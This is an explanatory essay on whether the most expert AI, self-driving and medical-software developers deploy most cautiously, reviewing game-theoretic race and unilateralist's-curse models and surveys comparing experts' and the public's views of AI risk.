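# Do the most expert AI developers deploy least and leave others to set safety norms?

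## The claim and how it could be tested

An AI developer is an organisation that builds an artificial intelligence system and decides whether and how to release it. Deployment means making the system available for real use, outside tests. A common claim is that the developers who know a technology best are the slowest to deploy it, so less careful developers deploy first and their practice becomes the standard for the whole industry. Writers have made versions of this claim about self-driving cars and about the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It could also be tested on medical software.

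In its strongest form, the claim rests on how developers learn about failure. Long testing reveals rare failures that a demonstration doesn't, such as those that occur when a driver falls asleep while the car steers, a scan comes from an unusual machine, or a user talks a chatbot past its safeguards. After years of such testing, a developer has many reasons to wait, while a newcomer with a working demonstration has hardly any and so deploys first. Customers get used to the newcomer's product, investors and engineers go where the sales are, and regulators write rules around what people already use. When the experienced developer launches, it has to compete on terms set by a less careful company.

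Niedermeyer's *Dr AutoPilot and Mr Autopilot* (2019) described this pattern in driving, where Google cancelled a motorway driving aid and Tesla sold a similar one, and warned of a precedent that would justify the next risky launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a more general version in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not yet happened, so the passage is a forecast. Anthropic also uses it to justify dropping a commitment in an earlier version of the policy to bring the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did.

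### Three claims in one

The argument contains three separate claims:

- Expertise brings restraint.
- Restrained developers lose influence over norms.
- The least cautious developers therefore set the norms.

Expertise means an organisation's accumulated technical and operating experience with one kind of system. Restraint means delaying, narrowing or cancelling a deployment because of its risks. A norm is whatever an industry treats as acceptable practice. The claim links the three in a chain, in which expertise leads to restraint and restraint leaves others to set norms, but each part can be true while another is false.

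A company can have expertise without restraint. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies were giants of their industries and still are. Two examples cannot show that expertise and restraint are unrelated in general.

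Restraint can also hurt a developer when its competitors are experts too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic lost the customer, and presumably some of its say over how the military uses AI, though its app also rose to the top of Apple's download charts that week. Many people in the industry believe that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a statement, signed by people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which said that "intense competitive pressure" stops any single laboratory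 from slowing down alone.

Experts might instead hold back and still keep their influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful practice spreads. Rivals can adopt published safety techniques. Job candidates who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own company's success. Amodei also admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

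Careful developers might lose influence without careless ones gaining it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers how the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful systems, because developers who spend less on safety can increase capability faster. But he also points to the drug industry, where companies compete hard and gain from being first, without an obvious race to the bottom (competitors cutting safety effort because each fears losing to a less careful rival). Regulation, legal liability and market forces may have raised the minimum standard of safety enough to prevent one. The least cautious developer may also go first even when all are equally expert, because of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides whether a step is taken if any of them can take it alone.

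### Three industries

In driving, the main division is between driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times, and driverless operation, in which a car uses public roads with no human driver responsible in the vehicle. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses a scale of levels from the engineering body SAE. Driver assistance that steers and brakes under supervision is Level 2. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which in mature form do all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather. A company that sells driver assistance relies on an attentive customer, while a company that runs driverless taxis can't, so they are not simply fast and slow developers of the same product.

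Medical AI includes software that reads scans or warns that a patient is getting worse. In the United States, software that counts as a medical device usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without new clinical trials. Approval is harder for drugs because the FDA generally requires empirical studies of their effects on health indicators chosen in advance, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, notes. After software is cleared, a hospital still has to buy it, connect it to its records and decide which staff see the results. The hospital may or may not first run a local evaluation, a test on its own patients' data. Deployment therefore depends on decisions by both the developer and the hospital, and either may be the more expert.

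A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before a release, its developer trains it, tests it for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and adds safeguards. The developer then chooses whether to give access to its own staff, a few partners, paying customers, or anyone who wants to download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Deployment can also happen inside the company, because staff may use a model for real work long before outsiders can. In November 2026, Mills reported fears at two companies about models that the public had never used, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased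 AI models are too unsafe*. Holding such a model back from customers is restraint in one sense, but the developer has still deployed it if engineers rely on it every day.

### Habits, standards and laws

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) places norms on a scale from recommendation to requirement. Three kinds matter here. A market habit is an unwritten practice that buyers and rivals treat as normal. Companies follow a written standard, such as a technical standard or a safety framework, by choice. A law binds everyone it covers, and a court or agency can enforce it.

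Developers' habits matter most in a young industry. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. A company's written policy can also build in its rivals' habits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines frontier developers' policies that compare a new model's risk with a baseline such as competitors' models. This method is appealing in practice because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is hard to estimate. But if a rival has already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, that release raises the baseline, and a second such model adds little risk by this measure.

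Careful practices can spread the same way. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One developer may therefore shape what customers expect while another shapes the law, so a finding that careless developers set the norms means little unless it specifies which kind of norm.

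### Measuring expertise and restraint

Neither quality is directly visible, so any test needs indicators that an outsider can count or date.

| Industry | Indicators of expertise | Indicators of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Years of work; test miles; driverless miles; human-factors staff | Later launch; fewer roads or lower speeds; longer testing with a safety driver; a cancelled feature |
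| Medicine | Clinical trials run; patients studied; clinicians and statisticians on staff | A trial before sale; use in fewer hospitals; local evaluation; a withdrawn product |
| Frontier models | Years of work; models trained; safety researchers on staff | Later release; access for selected users only; outside testing; a shelved model |

Each indicator of expertise has a weakness. Years in operation distinguish carmakers well but hardly distinguish frontier developers, since none is much more than a decade old, as Barkett and colleagues observe. Staff numbers indicate what employees might know, but decision-makers may not act on that knowledge. Gizmodo reported that executives at Uber's self-driving division ignored detailed calls from their own safety team before one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

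Long experience can even make people less cautious. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had documented erosion of the seals in its booster rockets over several years. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until those who urged delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues call this false assurance from prior success. They chose *Challenger* and their other cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say such cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in disaster. The cases are still a good reason to leave open whether expertise makes developers more or less restrained.

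Delay is the easiest form of restraint to measure because it has dates. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. It also began a trial rule that, for 14 days after a model that advances the frontier finishes training, the company will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares those 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants regulators to require. Both steps slow development and internal use, but neither directly postpones a product that customers are waiting for.

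Statements are weaker evidence than dates. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, or else show that they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the regulated companies. The dare is hostile, but it is a sound test, and at least one pledge from that day partly passes it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, whether or not other companies did the same.

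How much evidence a developer had each time it widened access, and whether it stopped when the evidence turned bad, is a better measure of restraint than how much it deployed. One developer might test for eight years and then, with good evidence of safety, put 3,000 driverless cars on the road. Another might launch after a year with almost no evidence and attract only 200 customers. Judged by volume alone, the first would look more reckless. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, but it could have reached that total with great care or with very little.

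### Rival explanations

Suppose the data do show experienced companies holding back while newcomers go ahead. Expertise may still have nothing to do with it.

Concern for reputation is one alternative explanation, because large companies have more to lose from an embarrassing product and also tend to be the experienced ones. Gaurav Nemade was the first product manager of LaMDA, a chatbot that Google built before ChatGPT and did not release. He attributed this to public relations worries in an interview with Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Fear of embarrassment delays products, but it guards against bad publicity, and the worst risks may not be the ones that attract it.

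Legal liability works in a similar way. Consumer Reports quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying it would be "morally wrong" to withhold safety-improving features for fear of criticism or lawsuits. Musk sells such features, but fear of lawsuits can still be a motive for holding back. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied industries where workers fall ill long after exposure to a hazard and the damages are large. Companies in these industries have an incentive to pass dangerous tasks to separate firms, and their analysis of the US economy from 1967 to 1980 linked liability to the entry of small firms. This produces the pattern in the claim, with a big company holding back and a small one going ahead, because of who can afford to lose a lawsuit.

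A company may also be protecting an existing business. A new product can reduce sales of an old one, and strict rules can keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked for it to slow down. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants for driverless cars likewise favour a company with years of test data. Neither observation shows that the safety argument is wrong. A company can be sincere and still stand to gain, so its public reasons cannot settle what motivates it.

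Sometimes a company doesn't release a product because it isn't finished, as when it cannot build a reliable driverless car. That isn't restraint. Calling a decision restraint requires evidence that a working version existed and that the company held it back because of its risks, ideally from documents written at the time rather than interviews years later.

The hardest problem is reverse causation, because developers gain operating experience by deploying. A company can collect 200 million driverless miles only by putting driverless cars on the road. For frontier models, Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to judge a system comes from building it. A simple comparison of experience with deployment would therefore show the most expert developers deploying the most, even if expertise made each of them more careful. The remedy is to measure expertise just before each deployment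 decision, and to count test miles or trials separately from experience with paying customers.

### The trouble with famous pairs

Much of the argument about expertise and restraint relies on pairs of companies, one careful and one bold. Such pairs are easy to find even where no pattern exists. Suppose five of ten experienced developers and five of ten novices are careful, so that expertise makes no difference. There are 100 ways to pair an experienced developer with a novice. In 25 of these pairs, only the experienced developer is careful, and a writer could use any of them to illustrate the claim. In another 25, only the novice is careful, and in the remaining 50 the two behave alike.

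The more careful company in a pair may also turn out to be less careful than it seemed. Gizmodo reported that a senior executive in Google's self-driving division exempted himself from the test rules, caused a serious crash and never told the police that the car had been driving itself. It would be fairer to choose the companies before looking at how they behaved, for example by including every holder of a state permit to test driverless cars or every maker of one type of cleared device.

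## Models of who deploys first

A model can show what would have to be true for expertise to lead to restraint, although comparing famous pairs of companies cannot show whether it does. The best-known model, the unilateralist's curse, leaves out profit and recklessness. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a certain step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should.

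*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), used rabbits to illustrate the problem. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, even though everyone else had held back.

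### One optimist is enough

In the model, several developers can each release a system. The release has a true value to society, positive or negative, that is the same whoever makes it. No developer knows this value. Each makes an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. A developer deploys if its estimate is above zero, and one deployment is enough to cause the whole benefit or harm.

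Suppose the release is harmful, and let p be the chance that a single developer's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. That developer holds back with probability 1 − p, so all N developers hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one deploys is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Unless p is zero, P rises towards certainty as N grows. Suppose the true value is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A single developer then deploys by mistake 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is 29.2% with two developers, 57.8% with five and 82.2% with ten. The chance rises even though each developer is as careful as before, because there are more chances for one of them to overestimate the value by enough to deploy.

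By contrast, society rarely misses out on a good release. If the true value is +1, all five developers must underestimate it badly enough that none of them releases, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

The chance of a harmful release depends heavily on how independent the developers' errors are. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would make the same mistake, and the chance would fall back to 15.9%. Real developers share public tests and methods but also have private data, so their errors are probably partly independent.

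Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and none knows how much oil it holds. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. With five bidders and errors of the size used above, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, even though the bidders' average estimate is right. A company that overpays bears the loss itself and may bid less next time, but a developer has less reason to learn from a harmful release that mostly hurts other people.

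Armstrong (2016) gives an example in which one actor's decision harms the rest of the world. Pumping sulphates into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, and most cities could probably afford it. If each potential actor decided alone, the one with the lowest estimate of the harm would start, even if most of the world thought it was a terrible idea.

### Four experts and a novice

In the basic model, all developers judge equally well, so it cannot show the effect of expertise. Suppose four of the five are experts, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fifth is a novice, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The true value is still −1.

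| True value of the release | Chance that each expert deploys | Chance that the novice deploys |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| +1 | 97.7% | 69.1% |

Adding the novice raises the chance that someone makes the harmful release from 8.8% to 36.9%, as much as adding sixteen more experts would. The novice deploys in about 84% of the cases where the harmful release happens. Someone who studied only harmful releases would therefore usually find a novice among the deployers, and might conclude that experts hold back.

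When the release is good, the pattern reverses. Each expert deploys with 97.7% probability and the novice with 69.1%, because an inaccurate judge misjudges good releases as well as bad ones. Better judgement therefore predicts better-chosen deployments rather than fewer. If half of all possible releases are worth +1 and half −1, experts and novices each deploy half the time, but 97.7% of an expert's releases are good, compared with 69.1% of a novice's.

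In this example, experts deploy less often than novices only when most possible releases are harmful. If four in five are harmful, an expert deploys 21% of the time and a novice 39%, compared with 79% and 61% if four in five are good. The claim that experts deploy least is therefore more plausible early in a technology's life, when most working prototypes are not yet safe enough to sell.

The assumption that a release has the same value whoever makes it is also doubtful for AI. Publishing a secret has much the same effect whoever does it, but a driverless car from an experienced company is probably safer than one from a beginner. Suppose the expert's release is worth +1 and the novice's −1. The expert is then much more likely to deploy than the novice, with a probability of 97.7% compared with 30.9%.

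### What a rival's silence reveals

The curse affects people who act on their own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. Sensible bidders in an auction avoid this by bidding less than their estimate, because winning would mean everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues work out the same correction for their model, assuming that values average zero and errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if there are two actors, and above 1 if there are four.

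With four actors, the correction cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from about 50% to 8.8%, while someone still takes a step worth +1 about 94% of the time. But to use it, the actors need to know roughly how many others face the same choice and how accurate they all are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, which is one reason they propose a principle of conformity that makes people less ready to act alone.

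*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, extends the argument with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 result about juries. A developer's decision changes the outcome only if every other developer holds back, so a rational developer should assume that they all have.

Suppose there are five developers, a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each developer's private assessment is right 75% of the time. One developer gets a favourable assessment. If the other four would have deployed on a favourable assessment but haven't, they must all have got unfavourable ones. The formula in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* then gives a 1/(1 + 3³), or 3.6%, chance that the release is good, so the developer should hold back.

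But if all five reason this way, they all stay silent whatever their assessments, so their silence carries no information. A favourable assessment is then right 75% of the time and is worth acting on. The contradiction is resolved if each developer with a favourable assessment deploys with a probability that makes deploying and waiting equally good, which is 43% in this example.

The result is better, though still poor. Someone makes a bad release 43% of the time, compared with 76% if everyone follows their own assessment. As the number of developers grows, the rate of bad releases under this approach levels off near 42% instead of rising to 100%. But nobody makes a good release 14% of the time, compared with 0.1% before. A majority vote among the five would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

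People seem to reason somewhat like this. The essay cites an experiment in which individual jurors' votes reflected the strategy, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. It also cites a study of federal auctions in which companies bid quite rationally. AI developers have a harder task, because a silent rival may have tested the same product and found it dangerous, or may not have finished building it. A novice can learn from an expert's restraint only if it knows that the expert had something to release, so companies that shelve a product in secret give their rivals no warning.

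### When the lone actor is right

Another reply is that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, lists people who defied those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so another rule favouring conformity would slow progress.

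Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. In the 2013 version, they call it "embarrassing" that their principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, that humanity may have been lucky, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference.

A list of heroes has the same weakness as a list of famous company pairs, because the author can choose cases that fit. The point about existing pressures is stronger. If lawyers and publicists make a large company more cautious than the risks justify, an outsider's release may correct the error. Whether this happens depends on the industry and the product. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

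### Why companies race and why they wait

Developers also want to make money, and being first can help. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the first company can keep its methods secret or patent them, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce data, hardware and staff before its rivals. These advantages can start a race to the bottom, which in the worst case continues until winning is barely worth the risk.

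Late entrants also have advantages, since they can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own analysis as a pessimistic scenario that requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They also note research finding that a developer with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. An experienced company may therefore look restrained only because it has no close competitors.

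Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show how the same basic situation can produce either a race or too much waiting. Their model has two identical firms and two periods, and it works as follows:

1. Each firm has a product that may be unsafe. Because the firms use similar methods, their risks are correlated, so if one product is unsafe the other is more likely to be.
2. In the first period, each firm either deploys or holds back and runs tests. Deployment always reveals whether the product is safe. Tests never raise a false alarm, but they may miss a danger.
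3. A safe product earns a profit. An unsafe one costs its maker damages, and the maker then withdraws it.
4. If one firm deploys first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other arrives in the second period.

The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, calculated from their formulas with two sets of numbers. A profit of 1 is what a firm earns in one period from a safe product with no competitor. Damages from an unsafe product are also 1, and both periods count equally.

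| What the firms do in the first period | Example A: the race | Example B: the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.302 | 0.092 |
| Both deploy | 0.282 | 0.100 |
| This firm deploys, its rival holds back | 0.333 | 0.020 |
| This firm holds back, its rival deploys | 0.231 | 0.180 |

In example A, each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, the risks are partly correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and tests catch every danger. A firm that deploys without waiting for a test expects to lose 0.04 in the first period, because it has a 48% chance of gaining 1 and a 52% chance of losing 1. A test would reveal the same information without any loss, so the two firms together do best if both hold back.

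But if both products turn out to be safe, which happens 36% of the time, the early firm keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%. This is worth 0.071 on average, more than the 0.04 it expects to lose. Each firm earns more by deploying, regardless of what the other does, so they race to the bottom and both end up with 0.282 instead of 0.302.

A race can also start only because each firm expects the other to deploy, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. If the early firm keeps only 60% of the market, the advantage is worth 0.036, too little to justify deploying alone. But when both firms deploy they share the market, so each expects to lose only 0.02 in the first period, and a firm does better to deploy if its rival does. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both firms hold back and one where both deploy.

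In example B, each product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and the two products' risks are identical. Tests catch only 80% of dangers, and going first secures only 55% of the market. Together the firms would earn slightly more if at least one deployed, because its launch would show for certain whether both products were safe. But each firm earns more by holding back than by deploying, whatever its rival does (0.180 if the rival deploys and 0.092 if it doesn't), so neither deploys.

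Choi and colleagues find that a larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. Where a race is possible, closer correlation between the firms' risks also makes it more likely. As the danger grows, firms shift from racing to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that they hold back whether they compete or cooperate. Firms don't have to be identical to have an incentive to wait. In *Who goes first?* (Wagner 2018), investors with unequal information can also delay strategically in order to learn.

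### How better tests delay a launch

Choi and colleagues model competing firms as identical, so they cannot show whether the expert or the novice deploys first. Their simpler model of a firm with no competitor is more useful for that question, because one measure of expertise is how many dangers a firm's own tests catch.

If a product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, with damages and profits as before, launching at once is worth 0.20, since the firm can withdraw the product if it fails and keep selling it if it works. A firm whose tests catch 90% of dangers expects 0.34 if it tests first, so it waits. A firm whose tests catch only 30% would still miss most of the dangers and expects to lose 0.02 by testing and then launching, so it launches at once and lets its customers find the problems.

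This is the best support for the claim in any of these models. The two firms face the same risk and the same damages, and the one with better tests goes second. But it still launches in the second period whenever its tests find nothing, which happens 46% of the time. Its reason for waiting is commercial, since good tests save it money on damages. If the law made a firm pay for only a small part of the harm it caused, even an expert firm might launch at once.

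### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that rivals would keep racing however disastrous a mistake could be. In the paper's model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it wins nearly everything, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer equally.

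The leader's expected payoff is the value of the prize times the chance that the system is safe, minus the expected loss from catastrophe and the cost of building the system. The follower gets no prize and pays nothing to build, but faces the same expected loss from catastrophe. To decide whether to lead, a rival subtracts the follower's payoff from the leader's, so the shared loss cancels out.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, costs 8 to build and would cause 100 in damage to each side if it failed. Leading beats following once the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 35. Between 10 and 35, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both sides race towards an expected loss. If the damage doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 60 while the lower stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

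Tan's discussion of confidence is the most relevant to expertise. Suppose one side believes that its own system would be 80% safe and its rival's only 75%. Going first then has the extra benefit of preventing the more dangerous launch, and the smallest prize that makes deploying better than following drops from 10 to 3.75. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium", and cites Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as leaders who have justified speed this way. Expertise can therefore speed up deployment if experts think that somebody worse will otherwise go first. Tan presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is different, because the developer acts on its low opinion of its rival, even if it judges the technology correctly.

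All this assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy anyway. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the harm from catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable before a race begins if that harm exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that pausing becomes the best choice for a country racing to build superintelligence once the potential harm from catastrophe outweighs the expected payoff from the race.

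### Harms that only deployment reveals

Waiting makes sense only if a developer can learn something while it waits. Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms appear only in use. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once millions use it. Laboratory tests work best when the process they study stays the same outside the lab, but people often change their behaviour in response to a new product.

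Gans asks what a planner who cares about all of society should do. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 40% chance of also causing damage of 3. The expected damage from one period of use exceeds the benefit by 0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing from that use would reject the system. But if full use reveals whether the damage is real, and the planner can then withdraw the system, there is a 60% chance of safely enjoying the benefit later. If the later period counts for 90% as much as the first, that chance is worth 0.54, which is more than the expected loss of 0.2, so the planner should adopt the system at once.

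If adoption cannot be undone, an optimistic planner should slow down because a mistake would be permanent, but a mildly pessimistic planner may still gain from a small trial. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm without deployment, Gans finds no reason to speed up adoption in order to learn.

An expert developer may therefore deploy early out of care. A company that knows its tests miss certain failures could release a model hosted on its own servers to a few thousand users, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Publishing the model's weights would be much harder to justify this way because it can't be undone. Gans's planner counts everyone's losses, but a company may count only its own and use the argument to excuse testing on the public.

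### What the claim needs

Experts deploy less than novices only if most of the systems developers could release are currently harmful. Otherwise, developers with better judgement would release more. Experts must also learn more from tests than from customers, and they must not believe that a worse rival will launch if they wait. Novices must either be too optimistic or fail to recognise the experts' hesitation as a warning. These conditions are more likely to hold for a young technology with good tests than for a mature one, or one whose main harms come from how people react to it.

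An expert developer that holds back loses influence only if its competitors' early lead lasts. A company that arrives late with a safer product loses little if customers switch easily, but it may never catch up if data, habits or contracts keep them from switching.

None of these models covers the last step, from leading the market to setting the norms. They describe prizes and market shares, but a company can have 70% of the customers and no say in the law. The claim holds only if buyers, rivals and regulators keep treating the first product as the standard even after it has caused harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that launches an unsafe product has to withdraw it, and a rival with a safe one takes the whole market.

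## Surveys and experiments on knowledge and caution

Formal models can show when better judgement would make a developer wait, but not whether people who know more are actually more careful. Researchers have looked for a link between knowledge and caution among consumers, scientists, engineers, auction bidders and players of an AI race game. Many of these studies measured concern about a technology or willingness to use it. Neither is the same as restraint, because a person can worry about a product and still sell it.

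### Consumers who know less want AI more

The clearest evidence that knowledge makes people hold back comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) ran seven studies of how objective knowledge about AI relates to willingness to use it. People who knew less were generally more willing. In each of four polls, most respondents (64% to 74%) expected the opposite, and all 36 executives questioned at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

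| Who took part | Measure of receptivity | Difference that went with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Share of adults ready to adopt AI products | 6.1 percentage points lower where AI skills were twice as high |
| 234 undergraduates | Use of a chatbot for four written assignments | 0.05 points lower per correct answer |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | 0.09 points lower |
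| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | 0.10 points lower |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products | 0.04 points lower |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | 0.05 points lower on average |
| 1,006 online participants | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks | 0.12 points lower for tasks that seem to need human qualities, 0.08 points higher for others |

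The effects are modest. In the student study, students who gave ten more correct answers scored, on average, half a point lower on a scale from 1 (not using the chatbot) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation between students, which means many well-informed students were still keen to use the chatbot.

People who knew less about AI tended to see it as magical and feel awe at it, which made them want to use it. Those who knew more rated AI as more capable and feared it less, but held back because it had lost its magic. This differs from the claim about developers, which is that they hold back because they have seen how a system fails. An engineer who feels no awe at AI may still think the product is safe to sell.

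Consumers also decide only for themselves, so the studies are better evidence about markets than about developers. A company that launches early may find that its keenest customers are the people least able to judge the product. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) points out that stressing the "magic" of AI can encourage adoption but may also lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

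### Doubt among the people who build a technology

Sociology offers a more direct reason to expect caution among developers. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) discusses an idea from MacKenzie's earlier research on nuclear missile guidance, that people who produce a technology know its weaknesses first-hand and are fairly uncertain about it. Committed users one step removed from the work are the most confident, because they see the results without the doubtful choices behind them. People who are hostile to the technology, or committed to a rival one, are also uncertain. The committed users therefore form a trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. A start-up that builds its product on another company's AI model might be in that trough, and so might the sales staff of the company that made the model.

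Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and observed them at work. She found that producers and users of models were hard to tell apart, because people in several places contribute to the same model. Modellers were also sometimes worse than users at identifying their own models' shortcomings, so knowing a system better than anyone else does not guarantee judging it well.

### Specialists often worry less than the public

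Research on risk perception gives more reason to doubt that experts are especially cautious. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) compared how experts and several groups of lay people ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Experts were less worried than lay people about some hazards and more worried about others. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. But experts ranked X-rays 7th, and League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings broadly followed annual deaths, while lay people also weighed dread and the potential for catastrophe.

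AI specialists are clearly more positive about AI overall than the public is. For the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the public.

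*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Of 4,260 AI researchers worldwide, 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a separate survey of the British public. Fewer than one in twelve invited researchers responded. Both expert surveys date from 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that opinions may have changed. The US public remained wary in 2026, when 40% of adults in a Pew survey expected AI to harm society (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

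Much of the gap between researchers and the public concerns AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Scientists who see both have reasons to proceed as well as to be careful. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison that also found a gap in perceived risk, with US voters considering society-wide risks from AI more likely and more severe than experts did.

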